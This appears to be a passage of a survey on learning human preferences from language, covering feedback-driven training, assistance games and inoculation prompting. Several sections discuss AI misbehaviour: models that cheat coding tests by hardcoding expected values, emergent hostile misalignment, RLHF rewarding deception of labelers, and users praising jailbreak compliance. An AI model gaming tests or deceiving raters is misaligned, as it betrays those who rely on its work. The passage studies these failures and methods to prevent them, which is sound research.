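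A literal learner uses only what the message explicitly evaluates. The pragmatic learner adds two rules based on Grice's maxims. If a teacher mentions something without evaluating it, as in "pink circles", she probably means it is good. If she doesn't mention something, it probably isn't worth collecting.

When 148 new participants taught these systems live, the pragmatic learner earned 42.8 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 34.7 per cent for the literal learner and 35.0 per cent for a small neural network trained on the earlier games. Human learners had earned 44.3 per cent, though they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

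This work is from an earlier period, and its two rule-based learners relied on word lists. The second pragmatic rule suits a game in which most shapes are distractions, but it would fail for the basil's owner, who might complain about an answer's length and not mention its accuracy because he takes accuracy for granted.

### Choosing between an instruction and a description

The simulations in the first section favoured instructions for a single known situation and descriptions for many. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give a formula for when a speaker should switch. If the listener will make H choices before anyone helps it again, the value of saying u is:

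U(u) = (1/H) × U_now(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_later(u)

U_now is the reward the listener can expect from its present choice after hearing u, and U_later is the reward it can expect on average from a future choice. In an invented example, the instruction "Answer in under fifty words" is worth 2 to the basil's owner for this question and 0.2 for a typical later one, while the description "I read these on my phone" is worth 1.2 now and 1 later. If he has one question, he should give the instruction. If he has two, either works equally well. If he has ten, the description averages 1.02 per question and the instruction 0.38.

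In the paper's simulations, an expert advises a novice mushroom picker. If the novice will be picking alone for a long time, the expert may mention a colour because it will matter most later, even though it makes no difference to the present choice. A listener who assumed the remark was about the mushrooms in front of her would draw the wrong conclusion. The paper's pragmatic listener therefore jointly infers what the speaker values and how far ahead she is looking. In an experiment with people, it recovered the reward functions they were trying to convey.

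Even an instruction can describe a preference through its wording. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a traveller who asks a booking system for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. Going by the choice alone, she may like JetBlue, expensive flights or both. But she could have called it "the expensive flight", and didn't. Their model gives the probability of her words as a mixture:

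P(words | wants) = α × P(words that get the right flight) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe what she wants)

Suppose, to simplify, that she either likes JetBlue or likes paying more, with even odds, and that both phrases would get her this flight equally well. Someone who likes JetBlue would describe that preference by naming the airline 90 per cent of the time, and someone who likes paying more would do so 10 per cent of the time. If α is 1, her wording doesn't change the odds. If α is 0.5, it raises the chance that she likes JetBlue to 70 per cent.

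In a booking game with human players, this model was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a way to pick out a flight. That improvement matters if the system will book a user's next flight without asking.

### Learning from the next message

Large language models can interpret ordinary messages without word lists. If a user writes, "That was a lot to read," the model will usually produce a shorter answer. But the model's parameters stay the same, so it may be just as long-winded with the next user. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn what the model understands in the conversation into a lasting change. Their method, a form of self-distillation, works as follows:

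1. The model answers a prompt, and the user sends another message.
2. The developers add that message to the original prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes back over its old one token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes how likely it would have been to write each token with the user's message and without it.
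4. Training makes a token more likely if the message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

The size of the push on each token depends on its advantage:

A = log [P(token | prompt, later message, answer so far) / P(token | prompt, answer so far)]

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it ignored this instruction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and cuts the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.06. The advantage is then 0.05 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma, so training mostly teaches the model to stop after the first word.

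With a click, the basil labeler can only approve or disapprove of a whole answer, whereas a message lets someone penalise one part and leave the rest alone, provided the model understands it. If the basil's owner complained about the length, the model might become less likely to begin a third paragraph, but it wouldn't necessarily learn that one of the causes it had listed was wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, improved on all five of the main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score for following explicit instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. When it was trained on unselected conversations, its gains were smaller and its score on hard mathematics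 and coding prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, going from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but its score on the hard prompts also fell.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who preferred concise, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. One language model both played the user and judged the answers, so the test shows that the method can learn consistent preferences, but not how well it would learn a real person's.

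### What a follow-up message is about

The method assumes that the later message shows how the model should have answered. The assumption does little harm when the message is unrelated to the answer. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

Messages that mix complaints with new wishes are harder to interpret. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model split each message into parts and classify each part by comparing it with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to that request had to satisfy it, such as a factual correction. It is a "Spec" if it narrows the choice among answers that were already valid, such as a request for an analogy from cooking. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null".

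Only Fixes change how the model answers by default. A second component uses Specs to learn when to suggest a refinement, and the system learns nothing from Nulls. Without this separation, one user's request for a cooking analogy could make the model more likely to use cooking analogies with everyone. The same underlying model sorts the messages, though, so the system can still learn the wrong lesson from a message it misunderstands.

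Users can also write messages deliberately to steer the model towards responses it shouldn't give. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of conversations. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, and most of it was negative. Praise was rare, and in one of the collections, many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get round the model's safety training. Users were praising the model for going along with them. Such praise is a deliberate signal, because the user wants the model to respond to it, but developers wouldn't want to train on it.

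Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, using either the prompt and the complaint or the prompt alone. They then trained two older models on these answers. The table shows the results for one of the older models, Vicuna-7B, with conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with GPT models.

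| What the model trained on | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Old answers, marked good or bad by the user's reaction | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Across both models and both collections, using the complaints gave better results than ignoring them in three of four cases on MT-Bench's short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench's long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

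Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results on different tests with newer models, which learned from their own reading of each message. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change led to the better results.

### When thanks teach failure

Unlike the two earlier studies, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed models that kept learning from their own users for weeks or longer. It used small models and simulated users, in 127 runs of up to a year. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

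When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its average score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In year-long runs where it judged itself but could also read the user's words, its final score was 5.

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge model that read only the user's request and reaction, and never changed during a run. This worked reasonably well with users who spoke plainly, but with more lifelike users, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In one of them, a shopper asked for size 6.5 loafers and got nothing. He thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks with 92 per cent confidence. Each of the three runs had trained on one to three failures of this kind.

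The judge had detected that the user was being nice without identifying what he was being nice about. An improved version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then whether that verdict is good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14.

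By day 60, however, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, since some earlier runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

Across 97 of the two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so a few bad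 lessons might do less damage to a subtler skill.

A judge that correctly interprets a user's feedback can still train a model to fail if the user doesn't know whether the task was completed. Kongsilp repeated the experiment with customer-service tasks in which the customer couldn't see the company's database. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and sincerely thanked it, although it hadn't finished the job. The judge read such thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with this judge fell from completing 23 per cent of its test tasks to 4 per cent. Training on true outcomes also lowered the model's score, to 13 per cent, perhaps because most of its successes came from airline tasks and it got worse at the others. There were only three runs of each kind, so the gap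 between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance.

Self-distillation doesn't need a verdict of success or failure, but it wouldn't solve this problem either. A customer who believes that the flights are cancelled won't write anything that could correct the model. Lang and Forré's method for feedback from people who see only part of what happened would require knowing what this customer believed.

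Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or asking for the same thing again. People don't return purchases to be polite, but they have many other reasons for these actions, which may also come too late to be of immediate use.

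## Assistance games, in which person and machine pursue one goal

Training on approval would reward the model that a customer thanked for cancelling flights, even though it hadn't cancelled them. In an assistance game, the same conversation earns a low score because the score depends on whether the person gets what she wants, regardless of what she says about it. The person is also a player in the game, so she can choose her actions partly for their effect on the machine.

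### The definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), define an assistance game by listing its parts. In one example, a household robot helps look after a basil plant.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The plant is dry and its pot is too small |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and the robot | Watering, repotting, speaking, waiting |
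| T | The probability of each next state, given the present one and both actions | Watering usually makes the soil wet |
| Θ | The possible goals, of which θ is the person's | Leaves to cook with, or a handsome plant |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | Picking leaves is good for a cook's goal and bad for a decorator's |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and goal | Most people who grow basil cook with it |
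| γ | A discount on later rewards | A meal tonight counts for more than one next month |

At the start, chance draws a state and a goal from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, and see what the other did. They both try to maximise one expected total:

J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

The robot bases its actions on the states and actions it has seen, not on the rewards, so it has to infer θ from what the person does. It takes its prior from P₀ and updates it by Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot needs no other memory.

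A robot can share a person's reward function without sharing his appetites. By watching someone every morning, it may learn that he wants coffee, but it should then bring him coffee, not want coffee for itself. A later section discusses whether two players who share a reward function also share an intention.

### Why the person teaches

Learning from demonstrations usually assumes that the person acts as if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which acting this way can be a poor choice for her. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

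Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees her make two staples will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on her turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas alone she would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

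In an assistance game, the person teaches the robot because its output counts towards her score, not because the game rewards teaching itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that demonstrations are simply good performances.

The best joint plan requires the two players to agree on what each action means. The calculation works as though someone had programmed them both before the game began, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Two players who haven't coordinated beforehand may each follow a sensible policy that doesn't fit the other's.

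### Why the machine asks or waits

The robot's reasons to ask come from the same score. Suppose the basil's owner tells it to "deal with the basil". It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he wants the plant repotted and a 30 per cent chance that he wants it on the compost heap. Doing what he wants is worth 10, doing the other thing is worth nothing, and answering a question costs him 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

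- If the robot repots the plant at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If it asks first, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9.
- If he is already walking towards the shed, and seeing what he fetches would settle the matter, waiting might cost only 0.5. It can then expect 9.5.

If the robot is 95 per cent confident that he wants the plant repotted, acting at once is worth 9.5, which is better than asking. Whether the robot should ask also depends on whether he can correct a mistake. If correcting the robot and having it start again would reduce the value by 2, repotting at 70 per cent confidence is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which is also better than asking. Composting can't be undone, so a robot that is 70 per cent confident he wants the plant composted should still ask.

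*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. In its system, REVOIR, a model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question, estimates how good its next action would be after that answer, and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. A question therefore has no value if it would reduce uncertainty without changing what the system does.

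In cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences when it had example users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, some users could correct an answer after receiving it. With the small model tested here, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total for these users. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

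A system that learns a reward function first and optimises it afterwards has no such reason to ask. If it keeps only the best-fitting function, it acts as though the goal were certain. Even if it keeps a full range of possible goals, it can no longer consult the person when it acts, so it can at best maximise the average reward over that range. RLHF mostly follows this pattern. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that training on ratings of single responses discourages clarifying questions, and that labelers who can be fooled will reward deception. In an assistance game, fooling the person does not increase the reward, because the reward depends on her real goal. But developers have to compute that reward during training, usually by simulating people whose goals they have chosen, so the protection against deception depends on how accurate the simulation is.

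### The grass example

In an assistance game, the robot must decide how much the person is trying to tell it. Milli and Dragan's example, from the first section, has a woman walk to her goal by the pavement while a robot works out whether grass is allowed. With even odds at the start, a literal learner reasons that she would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed and always if it weren't:

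P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic learner assumes that she is teaching, and would have crossed the grass if she could:

P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0

If she crosses the grass, both learners put the probability that crossing is allowed at 1. To compare the learners, we can penalise each by the squared difference between its final probability and the truth (1 if crossing is allowed, 0 if it isn't), averaged over both kinds of lawn.

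| Learner | Person | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 0 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.06 |
| Literal | Only walking | 0.17 |
| Pragmatic | Only walking | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where the two players share a payoff. Let H₀ be a person who attends only to the task and R₀ the literal learner, which is the best response to her. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the pragmatic learner, the best response to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then:

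1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a literal learner with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal one. In the grass example, the literal learner draws too weak a conclusion from good teaching, but later evidence can remove its remaining doubt. The pragmatic learner treats an ordinary walk as a deliberate signal and assigns zero probability to something that may be true. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so this learner cannot explain what it sees if the person later walks across the lawn.

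The proof doesn't show which learner to build, though, because it compares pairs with different people in them, and developers can choose only the learner. With the penalties above, being pragmatic lowers the penalty by 1/18 when the person is teaching and raises it by 1/12 when they aren't, so it is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of people are teaching. The threshold would be different in other games.

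### What happened with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the two learners on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and stepping on a colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. These participants often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show that those colours were safe.

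As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal learner with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the pragmatic learner assumed, it did better than the literal learner, as expected.

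Milli and Dragan suggest that people trying to teach sometimes act literally. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the people who were teaching, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who were only playing. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal learner's hardly changed. This supports the explanation, but the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

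Giving the pragmatic learner a better model of teachers didn't fix the problem. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but it didn't improve the learner's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better for predicting behaviour and worse for inferring the intentions behind it. Their proof uses nine invented observations, which we can imagine as feedback on the basil answers. Three labelers want brevity, and one of them shrugs instead of complaining. Six want accuracy, and two of them shrug. A model in which each group shrugs a third of the time is exactly right, but a learner that uses it and starts from even odds learns nothing from a shrug. With a model in which the accuracy group wrongly shrugs two thirds of the time, a shrug moves the odds to two to one for accuracy. Those odds are correct for these nine people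 because the model's error happens to cancel the error in the starting odds.

### When a literal learner cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal learners have a different fault. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

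A block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If b is the robot's prior probability for the first shape, a literal learner that sees her place a block at the side will raise it to:

2b / (1 + b)

The calculation is the same as in the grass example, and it again gives two in three when b is one half. When b is 0.25, it gives only 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If she starts with a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and still completes the second shape. When b is below a third, she cannot get the first shape whatever she does, however reliably the robot thinks she chooses.

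A pragmatic learner reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top, since that move points to it. It therefore reads a block at the side as a request for the first shape, whatever its prior, and she can always get the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling. The office supplies example falls outside this class because she had to give up 0.02.

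They argue that the extra control is valuable even if the model of the person is inaccurate. Whether it is depends on how many people signal. Suppose b is 0.25 and a quarter of people do want the first shape. The literal learner always builds the second, so it satisfies 75 per cent of people. The pragmatic learner satisfies everyone who signals, but only 62.5 per cent of people who don't, because half of those who want the second shape happen to start at the side. It satisfies more people overall if more than a third of them signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test this with people, and Milli and Dragan's data suggest that even willing teachers don't signal consistently. However, the people who most need to overrule the robot's prior are those with unusual goals, and an average over everyone gives them little weight.

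### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games like the ones above, because the robot has to plan over everything it might later believe. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

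A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Even its best version built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy: early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place hardly any. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and who is winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network has four outputs:

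- which actions look promising for the assistant;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house;
- what the person will probably do next.

Before each move, the assistant simulates many continuations, using the network's predictions of the person's actions to sample what they might do and its predictions of the person's plan to estimate rewards. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a wooden block belongs in a certain place, putting one there is worth an expected 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to watch a little longer. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves selected by the search, and towards the plans and human actions that actually occurred.

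This practice requires a simulated person. A model trained purely on reward to build as well as it could, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, completed 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent. A model that only imitated recordings of five people was too slow, completing 9 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26 per cent and still predicted people's actions well. Assistants that had practised with the reward-trained models did worst when paired with other simulated people, which is good evidence that a wrong model of the person produces a poor assistant.

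Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built in ways similar to common AI products. The first predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident, as code-completion tools do. The second is the first assistant with further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
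|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

After a practice round, 16 people then each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant was which. On average, they rated the human's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

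The study shows that a large assistance game is solvable and that the resulting assistant is useful to real people. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat current training methods. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised at length in simulation. The study also did not include a comparison with full RLHF, because it is hard for a labeler to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. Participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

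### People who are still finding out what they want

People often discover their preferences only by trying things, but in the formal definition the person sees θ at the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple case in which the person is still learning what she prefers. In each round, she asks for one of several options, and the robot provides either that option or another one. She then finds out how good it was, while the robot sees only her requests.

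Suppose the basil's owner knows that he enjoys half his cups of ordinary tea. He would enjoy four in five cups of basil tea, but the first one he tries is bad, so he judges ordinary tea better and asks for it from then on. A robot that treats his requests as slightly unreliable reports of a settled taste will always bring him ordinary tea, and neither of them will find out that he would enjoy basil tea more often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a person always asks for whatever has been best so far and the robot provides whatever that person has asked for most.

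A robot can do better if it allows for the fact that the person is still learning which option he prefers. It occasionally brings him each option, less often over time, and otherwise brings the one he requests most. If he asks most often for the option with the best average so far, the pair will almost always end up with the best one. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes bring him tea he didn't ask for, and he may object to that.

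Someone who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose he asks for the same tea after a good cup and switches after a bad one. By himself, he would keep drinking ordinary tea 29 per cent of the time. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last cup was good, so it knows as much about the teas as he does. Together they can do as well as the best possible learner would alone.

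Lawrence Chan reviews this work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026) and considers the first of these results the main one, that a robot may prevent a person from learning if it ignores the fact that they are learning. Chan now finds the point about people who communicate well fairly obvious, and worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. The original paper used no data from real people, and it found robot policies by general-purpose optimisation, which offers developers little guidance on how to model human learning in a practical system.

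*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can learn from someone in this position. It first considers a person whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find the best option just by assuming that it is whatever the person chose last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss will then exceed the person's by at most 1.

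An observer may never find out how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who always asks for short answers may like detailed ones nearly as much or may detest them, and the requests would be the same. The difference matters when a short answer isn't available.

Mistakes make more of the preferences visible. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of the options, and these estimates gradually become accurate. An observer who knows β can then work back from how often she chooses each option, p(a), to its value:

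R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options]

If she asks for short answers 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, short answers score about 0.5 and detailed ones about −0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error also tends to zero if her own estimates improve quickly enough. They concede that this kind of person isn't realistic either, since she would have to know the values precisely to choose with exactly these probabilities. The result also concerns an observer who only watches, and they leave open how much more a robot could learn by acting, as Chan and colleagues' robot does.

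### Goals that the machine never considered

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that P₀ leaves out. Suppose the household robot considers only two possibilities, that the basil's owner wants leaves to cook with or that he wants a handsome plant. In fact he keeps it because a friend gave it to him, so he waters it carefully and hardly ever picks a leaf. If each thing he does is one and a half times as likely from someone who wants a handsome plant as from a cook, then after ten observations the odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of the handsome plant. The robot then calculates that it would gain almost nothing by asking him, and it might replace the plant with a better-looking one.

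Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero on houses it hadn't seen, but they came from the same collection as its training houses. The study therefore doesn't show how it would handle a different kind of structure, such as a bridge. REVOIR uses a language model to propose possible goals, so it can add new ones during a conversation. But it estimates a question's value by simulating answers from users whose goals are already on its list, so the chance that a user has an unlisted goal doesn't add to that value.

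Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention a safeguard from earlier work, in which a robot loses confidence and does nothing if the person's actions are unlikely under every goal it has considered. This would not help the basil's owner, whose actions are just what the robot would predict from someone who wants a good-looking plant.

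## How an explanation changes what is learned from the same feedback

A driving instructor asks a pupil to stall the car on purpose, so that he will know what it feels like, and says "Good" when he does. A pupil who understands the purpose of the exercise won't deliberately stall the car on the way home, but one who has learned only that stalling earns praise might. Since both pupils stalled the car and received the same praise, only their later driving shows whether they understood what the praise was for.

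Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by training two copies on exactly the same answers and changing only the text that goes with them, for example by adding a sentence to every prompt. The two copies can then behave very differently, so what a model learns depends on more than the answers. The added text may show the model what its trainers want, or it may change the result in some simpler way.

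### Asking for the fault during training

Suppose a company has thousands of answers by a gardener who is usually right about plants but flatters everyone who writes in. The company wants to train a chatbot that learns the gardening but not the flattery. It can add "Flatter the user" to every prompt during training and leave the sentence out when people use the chatbot, without rewriting the answers. Two research groups described this method, called inoculation prompting, in separate papers in October 2025.

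Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, on Python problems with cheating solutions. Each problem came with one test, and every solution in the training data passed it by just returning the expected value. For the inoculated models, the prompt also asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. The researchers then gave the models new problems without that request and ran the resulting code on the visible test and two hidden ones.

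The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. Wichers and colleagues tried four requests, and with two of them the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. They think it still learned Python syntax and the habit of following instructions. Four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one against writing C#, worked much worse, so a training prompt that merely differs from the later one isn't enough.

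Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions, half of them answered in Spanish and half in French. When later asked about other things, the model replied in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. They then trained it again with "You always speak in Spanish" added only to the Spanish half. When prompted without that sentence, this model never replied in Spanish. Inoculating the French half instead removed the French replies.

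They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostile views about humans. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt prevented almost all of this unrelated misbehavior. So did a prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors, but a similarly worded prompt that left out the errors did not.

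In a further experiment, a smaller model learned to write in capitals whenever its prompt said "You are Alice". A prompt that relied on this kind of association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. The effect therefore depends on the meaning of the added text, or at least on what the model already associates with it.

### Explaining away

If the sprinkler has been on, wet grass is no longer much reason to think it has rained. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training. If the prompt already explains why an answer is flattering, training on that answer need not make the model more flattering in general.

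Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy in RLHF, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β). They treat the reward as a combination of separate qualities, such as accuracy and flattery. Each quality i has a score cᵢ for how clearly an answer shows it:

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The formula assumes that the qualities are statistically independent. Now let u be an unwanted quality and P a sentence that asks for it. The sentence absorbs that quality's share of the reward to the extent that:

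log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

Here λ measures how strongly the sentence brings out the quality before any training. If the target probabilities are the same with or without the sentence, training has to add (1/β − λ) log c_u(x, y), which is zero when λ equals 1/β.

For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.8 for flattery and a plain one scores 0.2, the two are otherwise equally good, and β is 0.5. The reward then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by (0.8/0.2)², or 16. A chatbot that flattered 20 per cent of the time before training (odds of 1 to 4) will flatter 80 per cent of the time afterwards (4 to 1). The table shows the results for sentences of different strengths, assuming that the effect of training carries over in full when the sentence is removed.

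| Sentence added in training | Flattery before training, with the sentence | Training multiplies the odds by | Flattery after training, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16 | 80% |
| Mild (λ = 1) | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| Strong (λ = 2) | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| Extreme (λ = 3) | 94% | 1/4 | 6% |

In the last row, the sentence produces more flattery than the gardener's answers contain, so training has to reduce the flattery. But in every row with a sentence, the trained chatbot still flatters 80 per cent of the time if someone puts the sentence back.

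The account predicts that the sentences that best bring out a fault before training will also be the best inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the coding experiment with Qwen, inoculation worked even though none of the requests made the model cheat before training. Perhaps the requests raised the probability of cheating by too little to notice, or the model learned to follow them partway through training. Either would reconcile this result with the account, but nobody has shown that either happened.

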